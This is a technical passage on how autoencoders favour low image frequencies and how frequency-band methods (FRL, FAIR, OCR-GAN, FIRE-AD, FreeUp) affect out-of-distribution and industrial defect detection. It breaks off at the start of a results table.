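By Parseval's theorem, squared error gives the same weight to a unit of error energy at any frequency. The preference for low frequencies comes from the data, which has more energy there. In the eight-mode example, learning to reproduce frequency 1 can reduce the loss by 1, while learning frequency 8 can reduce it by at most 0.016. A network with limited capacity can therefore reduce the loss more by learning frequency 1.

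However, squared error does penalise a decoder for guessing at detail. Suppose the code specifies that a row of pixels alternates between 10 and 12, but not which value comes first. If the decoder picks an order at random, it is exactly right half the time and wrong by 2 in every pixel otherwise, so its average squared error is 2. If it outputs 11 everywhere, its squared error is always 1. Training therefore favours the uniform row, which loses the detail. Uncertainty about position affects fine detail most, because a one-pixel shift inverts the highest-frequency pattern but barely changes a low-frequency one.

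The encoder can also lose detail when it reduces the resolution of the image. Keeping every second pixel of (−1, 1, −1, 1) leaves (−1, −1), which is also what a constant row of −1s would leave. This confusion of a fast pattern with a slow one is called aliasing. *FAIR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a preprint on detecting industrial defects, names downsampling and the blur caused by squared error as the main reasons autoencoders reconstruct normal images imperfectly.

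Downsampling can preserve all the information in an image. An encoder could store the average of each pair of pixels in one channel and the difference in another, and the decoder could then recover both pixels exactly. Downsampling loses detail when the encoder adds too few channels to make up for the smaller grid. In one modern autoencoder for image generation, the grid shrinks by a factor of 32 in each direction and the code has 128 channels, so the encoder has to compress each patch of 3,072 numbers into 128.

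In the preprint *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how this model's encoder responds to fine detail. They removed frequencies above a cutoff from photographs and measured the spectrum of the resulting code. The high-frequency part of the code grew stronger as they raised the cutoff through three values, but weakened when they stopped filtering, even though images filtered at the highest cutoff looked almost identical to the originals. They suspect that the finest detail aliases into lower frequencies and takes up capacity there. The experiment measured the code and not the residual, so it supports downsampling as a cause only indirectly.

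### The order in which networks learn

Even a network that could eventually reproduce every frequency learns some of them much sooner than others. A linear autoencoder without a bottleneck shows this most simply. Suppose it starts by returning zero and training adjusts its weights in very small steps. For a mode of variance v, let a be the fraction of the amplitude that the network returns. The mode contributes v(1 − a)² to the loss, and the slope of this term is proportional to v, so the missing fraction shrinks as

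1 − a = e^(−2vt)

where t is training time. With variances of 1/f², frequency 8 takes 64 times as long as frequency 1. By the time 99% of the amplitude at frequency 1 is in place, 93% of the amplitude at frequency 8 is still missing. Real spectra are more extreme. In the datasets that Ramesh and colleagues examined, the largest variance was more than a million times the smallest, and they remark that fitting the small signal at the high-frequency end takes a large number of weight updates. Stopping early therefore has a similar effect to narrowing the code.

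This order depends on variance. If the training images had most of their energy at high frequencies, the same network would learn those first.

A better-known result is that neural networks can favor low frequencies regardless of their energy. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes increased from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The linear autoencoder would have learned the high frequencies first in that case. Random changes to the trained weights also damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones.

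Xu and colleagues made the same observation at about the same time and called it the frequency principle, while Rahaman and colleagues called it spectral bias. *Spectral methods* (2026) traces the later explanation to the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how certain networks change during training. Networks quickly learn patterns that have large eigenvalues under this kernel, and for some architectures those are the low-frequency patterns. For wide two-layer networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time proportional to the square of the frequency. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that networks also learn low frequencies first under other training algorithms, including quasi-Newton methods.

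In these results, "frequency" describes how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, not how fine the detail in an image is. Rahaman and colleagues' network receives a position and returns the height of the curve there. An autoencoder receives a whole image, so the corresponding frequency describes how abruptly its reconstruction changes as one image turns into another. A network that copies every pixel is perfectly smooth in this sense, since its output changes exactly as much as its input, yet it preserves the finest detail in the image. Spectral bias alone therefore does not imply that an autoencoder learns low image frequencies first, so it is not enough to explain why autoencoders blur images.

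The two kinds of frequency may still be connected. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) treated them separately in image classifiers and found that spectral bias is sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images. They did not study autoencoders, for which the variance argument is the more direct explanation.

### Measuring the error spectrum

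Anyone with a trained autoencoder and a set of images can check how its error depends on frequency:

1. Subtract each reconstruction from its input and take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the residual.
2. Square the magnitude of every Fourier coefficient.
3. Add up the squares in rings of equal frequency. A wave with i cycles across and j cycles down belongs to ring f if √(i² + j²) is at least f and less than f + 1.
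4. Do the same for the input, and divide the residual's energy in each ring by the input's energy in that ring.

Step 3 gives the absolute error spectrum and step 4 the relative one. In symbols, with R for the transformed residual and X for the transformed input,

absolute error(f) = Σ |Rᵢⱼ|², relative error(f) = Σ |Rᵢⱼ|² / Σ |Xᵢⱼ|²

where each sum runs over the waves in ring f. For a set of images, it is safer to add up both energies over the whole set before dividing. Otherwise a few images with almost no energy in some ring, such as blurred ones, can dominate the average.

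A relative error of 0 means that the network reproduces the ring perfectly, and a relative error of 1 is the result if it outputs nothing at that frequency. The error can exceed 1 when the decoder adds detail that is not in the input. If it returns the alternating pattern with its sign flipped, the residual has twice the amplitude of the input and the relative error is 4.

The absolute and relative error spectra can give opposite impressions of how well a network reconstructs fine detail. In the table above, the VAE's absolute error peaks at frequency 3 and then declines to 0.016 at frequency 8, its lowest value apart from the one at frequency 1. The error at frequency 8 is small only because the image has little energy there. The relative error shows that the VAE reproduces none of the detail at that frequency.

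Relative error shows how well the network reconstructs each frequency, while absolute error shows how much each frequency contributes to the detector's score, which is the sum of the absolute errors. For example, the VAE has a relative error of 100% at frequency 8, but that frequency contributes only about 5% of its total absolute error.

Small differences in procedure matter when comparing published spectra. Lieberman and colleagues average the magnitude of the Fourier coefficients without squaring it, so a coefficient three times as large counts three times as much instead of nine, and their spectra do not add up to the mean squared error. Image borders can also distort a spectrum. The Fourier transform treats the image as repeating, so a bright left edge and a dark right edge form a sharp jump that adds spurious high-frequency energy. Applying the same fade towards the borders to both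 the input and the residual reduces this distortion.

### Measurements on trained networks

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of industrial objects and textures. They trained denoising autoencoders on defect-free images and calculated the cosine similarity between each test image and its reconstruction at different frequencies. For normal images, similarity was highest at low frequencies and generally declined as frequency increased. Similarity also declined for images with defects, but the values differed from those for normal images in every frequency range.

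Liu and colleagues attribute reconstruction error to two sources. Blur and downsampling cause error in all images, mostly at high frequencies. Unfamiliar content adds error that can occur at any frequency, because a defect may be a fine scratch or a large stain. Blur makes detection harder because the error on a normal but finely textured region can exceed the error on a faint defect elsewhere in the same image. They built their detector, FAIR, around the difference between these two kinds of error.

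Cosine similarity compares the shapes of two signals and ignores their sizes. If a network returned every wave in a band at a tenth of its amplitude, the similarity would still be 1. The linear VAE does this at frequency 3, where the relative error is 81%. The decline that Liu and colleagues report must therefore come from something other than uniform shrinkage, and it could understate the total error.

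They also tested skip connections, which bypass the bottleneck by passing the output of early encoder layers straight to the decoder. With skip connections, the high-frequency error on normal images was much smaller. But the plain denoising autoencoder also reconstructed defects better, and for metal nuts and cables the curves for normal and defective images no longer differed significantly. The preference for low frequencies is thus partly a property of the architecture, and changing the architecture to reduce blur risks also removing the difference in error that reveals defects.

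Ramesh and colleagues trained a fully connected autoencoder on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They compared the singular vectors of the reconstructed dataset, which describe its main directions of variation, with those of the original dataset. The worst-matched vectors and the error were both concentrated at high frequencies. The code had 1,600 numbers and each image had 3,072, so a linear autoencoder could keep waves of up to about 13 cycles according to Lieberman and colleagues' formula. The length of the code is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and incomplete training may have contributed. The evidence is limited because Ramesh and colleagues compared the mean of the reconstructed images with the originals, and averaging can hide errors that differ from image to image.

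The pattern varies between networks. Lieberman and colleagues examined learned image compressors, which are autoencoders that store their code in as few bits as possible. They trained two designs on the same photographs to minimise squared error and compared them at settings with nearly equal total error. The scale-hyperprior model distorted high frequencies more than medium ones, while ELIC distorted all frequencies about equally.

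ELIC looks like a counterexample only because these errors are absolute. Photographs have much less energy at high frequencies, so an equal absolute error is a larger relative error there. The linear VAE with a sampled code similarly has an error of 0.1 at each frequency it keeps. When Lieberman and colleagues compressed images more strongly, ELIC's errors grew more at low frequencies. This would also fit the VAE example, where the error at a high frequency stops growing once the network has dropped that frequency completely. The scale-hyperprior model has a stronger bias, since even its absolute error is larger at the frequencies where photographs have less energy.

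They also gave the compressors corrupted photographs, this time measuring error by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 when the squared error falls to a tenth. PSNR was about 28 to 42 on clean photographs and about 22 to 40 on photographs with added snow, a mostly low-frequency change. With shot noise, which contains a lot of high-frequency energy, PSNR was in the low 20s at the mildest level and never exceeded 14 at the strongest. The severity of the noise affected PSNR more than the choice of compressor did. A detector based on these errors would react strongly to a grainy photograph of a familiar scene.

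Errors caused by unfamiliar content need not be at high frequencies, as the defects in Liu and colleagues' work suggest. A preprint on sensor data, *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), gives a single example from time series. The autoencoder's error on the complete signal was too small to reveal an anomaly. Comparing the signal with its reconstruction in separate wavelet bands, which divide a signal by scale, showed a larger error, most clearly in the coarse, low-frequency band.

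The training data matter as much as the architecture. Suppose the eight-mode images show a woven fabric whose threads repeat six times across the picture, and the variance at frequency 6 is 0.5 instead of 0.028. A linear autoencoder with three numbers in its code then keeps frequencies 1, 6 and 2, so it reproduces the weave and drops the smoother variation at frequency 3. Detail that is identical in every training image takes up no space in the code, because it belongs to the average image, which the decoder can store in its offset terms. An autoencoder trained on metal parts photographed in exactly the same position can therefore reproduce their outlines sharply. If the position varies by a few pixels, the outlines become high-frequency variation, and the network has to encode them or blur them.

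## Using frequency in training and scoring

To use the error spectrum, a builder can either keep the trained autoencoder and combine its errors differently, or change the training so that the errors separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly. Combining the errors differently takes much less work because it requires only a set of held-out ID images.

### Standardising the error in each band

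Total squared error is the sum of the errors in all bands, so it mostly follows whichever band varies most between images. A large deviation in a quiet band can disappear in the ordinary variation of a noisy one. To prevent this, the builder can compare each band's error with what is usual for that band:

z_b(x) = (e_b(x) − μ_b) / σ_b

Here e_b(x) is the error of input x in band b, and μ_b and σ_b are the mean and standard deviation of that error over held-out ID images.

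Suppose ID images have an error of 2 ± 0.5 in the low band and 20 ± 6 in the high band, and a new input has errors of 5 and 17.

| | Low band | High band | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID mean | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| ID standard deviation | 0.5 | 6 | about 6.0 |
| New input | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Standard deviations from the mean | 6 | −0.5 | 0 |

The standard deviation of the total assumes that the errors in the two bands vary independently. The new input's total error is ordinary, so a threshold on total error would not flag it, but its error in the low band is six standard deviations above the mean. A large, faint stain on a surface with slightly less texture than usual could produce this pattern.

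The detector still needs a single score. The largest z_b flags an input with too much error in any band. The sum of the squared z_b values, 36.25 here, also flags an input with unusually little error, such as a very smooth image.

Both of these rules ignore correlation between bands. Suppose the errors in the two bands usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. An input that is 1.5 standard deviations high in both bands is then fairly ordinary, while one that is 1.5 high in one band and 1.5 low in the other is strange. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Its square is

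(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation. It comes to 2.5 for the first input and 22.5 for the second, although the sum of squares is 4.5 for both.

Standardising makes an anomaly harder to detect when it is in the noisy band. An input with errors of 2 and 32 has a total two standard deviations above average. Its standardised errors are 0 and 2, and their sum is only 1.4 standard deviations above average, because the low band now contributes as much random variation as the high band. With ten bands, nine of them uninformative, the sum would be only 0.6 standard deviations above average. Taking the largest z_b avoids most of this dilution but raises the false-alarm rate, because any one band can trigger an alarm. If each of ten independent bands has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector's overall rate is almost 10%, so the builder should set the threshold on the combined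 score.

Reconstruction errors also tend to have a long upper tail, so an error six standard deviations above the mean is more likely than it would be under a Gaussian. Taking logarithms of the errors before calculating the mean and spread often helps. A band that barely varies across the ID images can cause false alarms. If every training photograph was taken under the same lamp, σ in the lowest band may be so small that a new bulb is enough to get an image flagged as OOD.

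Standardising can only reweight the autoencoder's errors. If the autoencoder copies a defect accurately in every band, no combination of its errors will reveal it, and the builder has to change the training.

### Weighting the training loss

The most direct change is to make errors in fine detail more expensive. Nakanishi, Sato and Terada (2021), in *Anomaly Detection By Autoencoder Based On Weighted Frequency Domain Loss*, a preprint, transform the image and its reconstruction into the frequency domain and minimise

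L = (1/MN) Σ w(u, v) |F(u, v) − F̂(u, v)|, with w(u, v) = √(u² + v²)

where F and F̂ are the Fourier coefficients of the image and the reconstruction, M and N are the image's dimensions, and (u, v) is the frequency. They use the absolute difference instead of its square so that a few large low-frequency errors do not dominate.

The weight grows in proportion to frequency, while the amplitude of waves in photographs falls roughly as 1/f. The two cancel, so leaving out any single wave adds about the same amount to the loss, whatever its frequency. Since there are many more waves at high frequencies, the weighted loss depends mostly on fine detail. It also gives frequency zero no weight, so as written it does not penalise a reconstruction that is uniformly too dark.

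After training with the weighted loss, Nakanishi and colleagues score images by plain squared error over pixels. They reason that if the network can reproduce ordinary edges and textures, most of the remaining error will come from defects. On MVTec AD, the AUROC averaged 0.76 over the 15 categories, compared with 0.70 for the same kind of autoencoder trained on squared error and 0.65 for one trained on structural similarity. The weighted loss did better than squared error on ten categories, tied on one and did worse on four. The AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.81 on pills and from 0.69 to 0.82 on screws, but fell from 0.80 to 0.71 on zippers.

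Leather stayed below chance, at 0.45. The network left errors on both normal and damaged leather, and Nakanishi and colleagues believe the high-frequency weight was too strong for a material with so much fine detail. They suggest adapting the weight to the spectrum of the images. With a fixed bottleneck, some trade-off between frequencies is unavoidable. If the squared error on the eight-mode images were weighted by f², dropping any one mode would add exactly 1 to the loss of a linear autoencoder. A code of three numbers might then keep frequencies 6, 7 and 8 and lose the overall shape of the object.

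### Adding a high-pass channel

Cai and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, change the input as well as the loss. Their method, frequency-regularized learning (FRL), has three steps:

1. Convert the image x to greyscale, blur it, and subtract the blurred version from the greyscale one. The result, x_H, contains mostly outlines and texture.
2. Add x_H to the colour image as an extra channel, and train a generative model on the combined input x_F = [x, x_H].
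3. Score a new image by S(x) = −log p(x_F) − L(x), where p is the model's probability and L(x) is the length of the image as a compressed PNG file.

The last term corrects for the tendency of such models to assign high probability to simple images.

The score is thus a likelihood with a correction. Reconstruction error contributes to it in only one of the three kinds of model that Cai and Li tested, the VAE. GLOW, a flow model, converts an image into a code of the same size through reversible steps, so it has no bottleneck and nothing to reconstruct. PixelCNN++ predicts an image pixel by pixel and has no code at all. In the VAE, the likelihood combines a reconstruction term with terms for how probable the code is. The reconstruction term splits into two parts:

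log p(x_F | z) = log p(x | z) + log p(x_H | z)

The high-pass channel contains no new information, since x determines it completely. It makes errors in fine detail count a second time in the VAE's reconstruction term, which has much the same effect as weighting the loss.

Cai and Li trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on nine OOD datasets. The table gives AUROCs for some of these datasets under plain likelihood, likelihood with the PNG term, and full FRL. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, LSUN contains photographs of rooms and other scenes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

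| OOD data | GLOW, likelihood | GLOW, with PNG term | GLOW, FRL | VAE, likelihood | VAE, with PNG term | VAE, FRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.070 | 0.883 | 0.915 | 0.081 | 0.907 | 0.854 |
| LSUN | 0.890 | 0.213 | 0.114 | 0.926 | 0.174 | 0.449 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.858 | 0.961 | 0.000 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.925 |
| Average of nine | 0.221 | 0.727 | 0.802 | 0.264 | 0.798 | 0.906 |

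With GLOW, FRL raises the AUROC on SVHN from 0.070 to 0.915 but lowers it on LSUN from 0.890 to 0.114. The PNG term accounts for most of both changes, while the high-pass channel adds 0.032 on SVHN and subtracts 0.099 on LSUN. An AUROC of 0.114 means the detector usually ranks LSUN scenes as more familiar than new CIFAR-10 images, so a builder who saw only the average could deploy a detector that fails badly on ordinary photographs.

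In the VAE, the high-pass channel mainly reverses losses caused by the PNG term. Its average gain of 0.108 comes entirely from noise and LSUN, while results on the other seven datasets get slightly worse on average. The pattern is similar when the training data is Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The supplement to *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* reports that the PNG term lowers the VAE's AUROC from 1.000 to 0.490 on noise and from 1.000 to 0.508 on LSUN, and that adding the high-pass channel restores both to 1.000.

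The results are more uniform when the in-distribution data is CelebA, a set of face photographs, and the four OOD datasets contain plants and animals, scenes, and textures. Plain VAE likelihood already has an average AUROC of 0.952, and FRL raises it to 0.984, with a gain on every dataset.

Cai and Li also varied the weight of log p(x_H | z) in the VAE's score without retraining. A weight of zero lowered the average to the level of the PNG term alone, and a weight of 1.5 raised it to 0.927. So the high-band error helped on these datasets, though they found the weight of 1.5 by looking at OOD results.

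The choice of filter matters more for some models than for others. Cai and Li describe FRL as insensitive to the size of the blurring kernel, as long as it is large enough. For PixelCNN++, however, the AUROC in the supplement rises from 0.887 with a kernel one pixel wide to 0.920 at 5 pixels, then falls to 0.859 at 21. A one-pixel blur should leave the image unchanged and the extra channel blank, so the widest kernel did worse than a blank channel. Wider kernels also let more of the middle frequencies into the "high-frequency" channel.

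### Restoring an image from its fine detail

FRL trains the network to reproduce detail that it might otherwise lose. FAIR, a detector by Liu and colleagues, instead supplies the detail and trains the network to infer the rest. It builds on their finding that ordinary blur causes mostly high-frequency error, while unfamiliar content can cause error at any frequency.

During training, they first damage a defect-free image with artificial defects. Some are patches of foreign texture in random shapes, and others are large pieces of the same image pasted in the wrong place, which can cover more than half of it. They then convert the image to greyscale and apply a high-pass filter that multiplies the amplitude at frequency D by

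H(D) = 1 / (1 + (30/D)⁴)

The filter keeps 94% of the amplitude at 60 cycles across the image, half at 30, about 6% at 15, and less than 0.1% at 5. A U-Net (an encoder and decoder with skip connections between them) learns to restore the clean, unfiltered colour original from the filtered image. At test time, the detector filters the new image the same way but adds no damage, then compares the restored image with the unfiltered input.

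If an otherwise normal metal part has a broad brown stain, the filter removes most of the stain but keeps the scratches and grain. The network then fills in the shading and colour that usually accompany such grain, so the stain appears in the reconstruction error. The skip connections can pass fine detail to the output, which keeps the error low on normal texture. They could also pass on a fine crack, so training includes artificial defects to prevent this.

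FAIR reached an average AUROC of 0.986 on MVTec AD and 0.967 on VisA, another set of industrial photographs. To isolate the effect of the filter, Liu and colleagues trained the same network on the same damaged images without filtering them, and it reached 0.955 on MVTec AD. A network that received the full greyscale image and had to restore only the colour reached 0.964. About a third of FAIR's gain over the unfiltered network could therefore come from removing colour.

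How sharply the filter cuts off also matters. The table compares three filters with the same cutoff on MVTec AD. The error is the mean squared error on normal images.

| Filter | What it does to low frequencies | Error on normal images (× 10⁻⁴) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | shrinks them gradually | 0.90 | 0.982 |
| Butterworth (used in FAIR) | shrinks them more steeply | 1.06 | 0.986 |
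| Ideal | removes them completely | 1.50 | 0.960 |

The gentlest filter gives the most accurate reconstructions but not the best detection, because it leaves enough of the low frequencies for the network to recover some of the anomaly. The ideal filter makes copying harder but leaves larger errors on normal images. The AUROC varied only from 0.976 to 0.986 when the Butterworth cutoff was moved between 10 and 90 cycles. The default settings are the ones that did best on the test images, so 0.986 is slightly optimistic.

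To score an image, FAIR compares the strength of edges in the input and the restored image at two scales, adds the difference in colour, smooths the result and takes the highest value, rather than using squared error. Liu and colleagues left lightness out of the colour comparison because illumination can vary between photographs. Gradual darkening with no change of colour would therefore produce a weak response even if the network restored the normal shading perfectly. Edges alone gave an AUROC of 0.984, and colour alone gave 0.872.

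### Reconstructing the bands separately

A third approach gives each band its own network. *Omni-Frequency Channel-Selection Representations for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces OCR-GAN, which is based on a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to distinguish them from real ones. In OCR-GAN, the generators are autoencoders with skip connections. The method blurs the input to get a low-frequency image and subtracts this from the original to get a high-frequency one. A separate generator reconstructs each image, and the sum of the generators' outputs is the final reconstruction.

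A channel-selection module links the two generators. After each encoder layer, it adds the features of both branches, averages the sum over the image, and uses the result to calculate two weights for every feature channel. It then multiplies the channel by one weight in the low-frequency branch and by the other in the high-frequency branch. The two weights sum to 1, so emphasising a channel in one branch suppresses it in the other.

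On MVTec AD, the original GAN had an AUROC of 0.602. Splitting it into two frequency branches raised this to 0.748. Adding channel selection, which exchanges information between the branches, gave a larger gain, to 0.969. The final version, which also trains the discriminator on artificially damaged images, reached 0.983.

Liang and colleagues also tested OCR-GAN on CIFAR-10, treating one class as normal and the others as anomalies. They say that the difference between frequency bands does not apply to this task, but OCR-GAN still reached an AUROC of 0.795, which was 0.070 higher than the next-best method in their comparison. They attribute this to the improved network reconstructing images better. The same improvement could account for part of the gain on MVTec AD, so the high AUROC there does not by itself show how useful frequency information is.

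OCR-GAN adds the two bands back together before it calculates the error. Nomura and Hachiya (2023), in *Frequency-dependent Image Reconstruction Error for Micro Defect Detection*, object that low frequencies dominate the combined image, so a tiny defect hardly affects the score. They studied casting pores in X-ray scans, which may be only a pixel or so wide. After reconstruction, their detector, FIRE-AD, splits both the input and its reconstruction into bands. It standardises the images and passes them to a second network, trained on artificial defects to mark anomalous pixels. In their experiments, this network received the complete images and the high band, but not the low band. The reconstruction training loss weights squared error in the high band 100 times as heavily as in the low band.

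Nomura and Hachiya report that FIRE-AD works especially well on micro defects, which they simulated by adding grey dots one pixel wide to normal images. On the ordinary defects of MVTec AD, most of which are much larger, its average AUROC was 0.945. DRÆM, an earlier detector with the same general design but no frequency separation, reached 0.972 under the same conditions. The gap was largest on pills, where DRÆM scored 0.981 and FIRE-AD scored 0.833. Focusing on the high band therefore made FIRE-AD worse at detecting defects that occupy other bands.

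### Separate autoencoders for encrypted traffic

Images of network traffic are a useful contrast because their energy is not concentrated at low frequencies. In the preprint *Decompose to Understand, Fuse to Detect*, Lian, Cao and colleagues (2026) arrange the bytes of eight successive packets as small images. Encryption makes the bytes look random, so neighbouring pixels have little in common and the high frequencies are about as strong as the low ones. Lian and colleagues argue that ordinary autoencoders are poorly suited to such data because they are biased towards low frequencies.

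Their demonstration of this is weaker than it looks, because they show that an existing detector, MFR, loses the high frequencies of traffic images but elsewhere describe MFR as applying a low-pass filter. If all frequencies had equal variance, a linear autoencoder would not favor the low ones. It also could not compress the images efficiently, and its error would be large whichever directions it kept.

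The FreeUp detector has one autoencoder for the low-frequency band of an image and another for the high-frequency band. It adds the input's true high band to the output of the low-band autoencoder, and the input's true low band to the output of the high-band autoencoder. The resulting sums, x̃_l and x̃_h, each approximate the complete image but contain the errors of only one autoencoder, so a poor reconstruction in one band doesn't disturb the training of the other.

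For each branch, a further layer estimates how uncertain the reconstruction is. It outputs the parameters of a distribution over the mean and variance of each value, including v, which acts as the amount of evidence, and β, which grows with the expected error. When FreeUp merges the branches, it weights each reconstruction by its v, adds up the two values of β, and then adds a term for disagreement:

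½ v_l (x̃_l − x̃_f)² + ½ v_h (x̃_h − x̃_f)²

where x̃_f is the weighted average of the reconstructions. This simplifies to

½ · v_l v_h / (v_l + v_h) · (r_l − r_h)²

where r_l and r_h are the residuals of the two branches. The final score is the variance of the merged mean, which increases with β. Reconstruction error therefore still enters the score, but its weight depends on how much evidence each branch has.

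The table gives AUROCs on three public traffic datasets. The single branches and the weighted sum come from the jointly trained model. The undivided network is a separate model without frequency separation.

| Score | CIC-IoT2023 | DoHBrw2020 | ISCX-Tor2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided network | 0.821 | 0.813 | 0.928 |
| Low branch | 0.756 | 0.775 | 0.923 |
| High branch | 0.572 | 0.673 | 0.783 |
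| Weighted sum of both branches | 0.756 | 0.773 | 0.923 |
| FreeUp | 0.867 | 0.854 | 0.955 |

The weighted sum is no better than the low branch alone, and a product of the two scores is slightly worse. FreeUp's merged score does much better, possibly because it measures disagreement between the branches, which neither can measure alone. The comparison also shows that standardising two scores to the same scale does not ensure that adding them will help.

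The advantage of two bands was smaller when Lian and colleagues trained the low-band model by itself. On ISCX-Tor2016, that model reached 0.951, compared with 0.955 for the complete system. On CIC-IoT2023, the gap remained large, at 0.771 compared with 0.867.

### Which band carries the signal?

These methods rest on conflicting claims about which frequencies reveal unfamiliar content. Cai and Li argue that high frequencies carry the outlines that identify an object, while low frequencies carry mostly background. In their example, images of cats and dogs differ from images of buildings with similar backgrounds much more clearly after high-pass filtering. Liu and colleagues argue that reconstruction error on normal high-frequency detail hides faint anomalies elsewhere in the image. Nomura and Hachiya argue that low frequencies hide tiny defects.

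Distinguishing the absolute size of a change from its size relative to ordinary variation resolves part of the disagreement. In the example with ID errors of 2 ± 0.5 in the low band and 20 ± 6 in the high band, an unfamiliar texture might raise the high-band error by 12, while a stain raises the low-band error by 3. The texture adds four times as much error, but its increase is two standard deviations and the stain's is six. High frequencies can therefore contain the larger difference between ID and OOD images, as Cai and Li expect, while the high-band error obscures other anomalies, as Liu and colleagues observe.

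It also matters whether the network can reconstruct a band at all. If it outputs nothing above some frequency, a familiar object and an unfamiliar one with equally detailed outlines have the same error above that frequency, even if their shapes differ.

Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection*, a preprint, compared the bands directly, using networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They removed all but one frequency band from ID and OOD images, passed the filtered images through a trained network, and measured how different the two sets of features were. Their measure, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

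MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are features of two random ID images, b and b′ are features of two random OOD images, and k is a similarity that declines with distance. MMD² is zero if the two distributions of features are the same, and it grows as images become more similar to others in their own set than to images in the other set.

Low-frequency bands gave weaker separation than middle and high ones across several OOD datasets and four ways of training the network, which supports Cai and Li's view. But Cheng and colleagues caution that the diagnostic does not show that high frequencies always help, or that they cause the proposed detector's improvement. The diagnostic also measures features from trained image encoders, not reconstruction errors. An encoder may easily distinguish the outlines of a cat and a building while an autoencoder blurs both equally.

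They then added a high-pass channel to the network's input, much as FRL does, and scored images by the Mahalanobis distance of their features. On CIFAR-100, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, this reduced the share of OOD images accepted from 33.4% to 25.7%. Over three repeated runs, the average share fell from 31.3% to 26.4%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.930 to 0.931.

The control experiments make it harder to attribute the improvement to high frequencies alone. Adding a low-frequency channel reduced the share to 28.0%, which is most of the benefit of the high-pass channel. With a blank channel, the share was 54.0%. A blank channel adds nothing to the first layer's output, so that network should have performed about as well as the original. The gap between the two is unexplained, and it is larger than the improvement from the high-pass channel.

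The two views apply to different kinds of shift. High frequencies are most useful when the change is local, such as a scratch, a pore or an unfamiliar texture. Liang and colleagues found that a high-frequency branch alone detected industrial defects better than a low-frequency branch alone. Cheng and colleagues used 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as ID data, and their detector accepted only 1.4% of images from a texture dataset. Low frequencies matter more when the change is in shading, colour or the arrangement of large shapes. In the same experiment, the detector accepted 52.0% of images from Places, a set of scene photographs, the worst result among the methods compared.

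Cheng and colleagues explain the failure on Places by saying that scenes require more attention to overall meaning. FRL's failure with GLOW on LSUN, another scene dataset, seems consistent with this. But Cheng and colleagues' detector accepted only 23.8% of the images from SUN, also a scene dataset, which was the best result in the comparison. The high-pass channel also improved detection of Places images when CIFAR-100 was the ID data. The name of an OOD dataset is therefore not a reliable way to predict which frequency band will help detect it, and the same scenes can be easy or hard to detect depending on the ID data.

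## When unfamiliar inputs are easier to reconstruct than familiar ones

Score inversion occurs when OOD inputs have lower reconstruction errors on average than ID inputs. The AUROC then usually falls below 0.5, and a detector that flags high errors accepts most of the inputs it should reject. In an extreme example, Graham and colleagues' autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.03 on house numbers after training on photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers were unfamiliar, but they were also simpler than the photographs.

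### How blur lowers the error

The eight-mode image shows how simplicity alone can cause inversion. A linear autoencoder with a code of three numbers loses frequencies 4 to 8, which gives an expected error of 0.166 on a clean image. If the camera goes slightly out of focus, and the blur halves the amplitudes at those frequencies but leaves the others unchanged, the expected error falls by three quarters, to about 0.042. It falls because the blur weakens only detail that the autoencoder would have discarded anyway. If the modes are Gaussian, the AUROC for detecting blurred images is only about 0.1.

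The linear VAE from the same example, with s = 0.1, also makes errors at frequencies 1 to 3, and blur doesn't change those errors. Blurring the images lowers its expected error from 0.306 to 0.182, so the inversion is milder. An autoencoder with a code of eight numbers reconstructs clean and blurred images perfectly, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Extra capacity can therefore turn an inverted detector into one that does no better than chance, but it doesn't give blurred images a higher error than clean ones.

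Dividing the error by the total energy of the image does not help either. The ratio is 10.9% for clean images and 3.0% for blurred ones, so blurred images still score lower. Dividing by only the energy at frequencies 4 to 8 gives exactly 100% for both. This corrects the inversion, but the score can no longer distinguish blurred images from clean ones, because they differ only in how much fine detail they contain. In this example, measuring fine detail directly in the input would be a better way to find blurred images than using the reconstruction.

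### An experiment with blurred video frames

The 2026 preprint *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* reports the same effect in a large VAE. The test used 200 sharp video frames and five blurred versions of each, with the blur following the movement in the scene, so that static areas stayed nearly sharp. The preprint gives the results as PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

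PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE)

where M is the largest possible pixel value, so a higher PSNR means a lower error. People who restore damaged images usually calculate PSNR between the restored image and a clean original. Here it compares each input, sharp or blurred, with the network's reconstruction of that same input. A high value on a blurred frame therefore means that the network reproduced the blur accurately, and not that it repaired the frame.

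| Frames | PSNR, VAE | AUROC, VAE | PSNR, plain autoencoder | AUROC, plain autoencoder |
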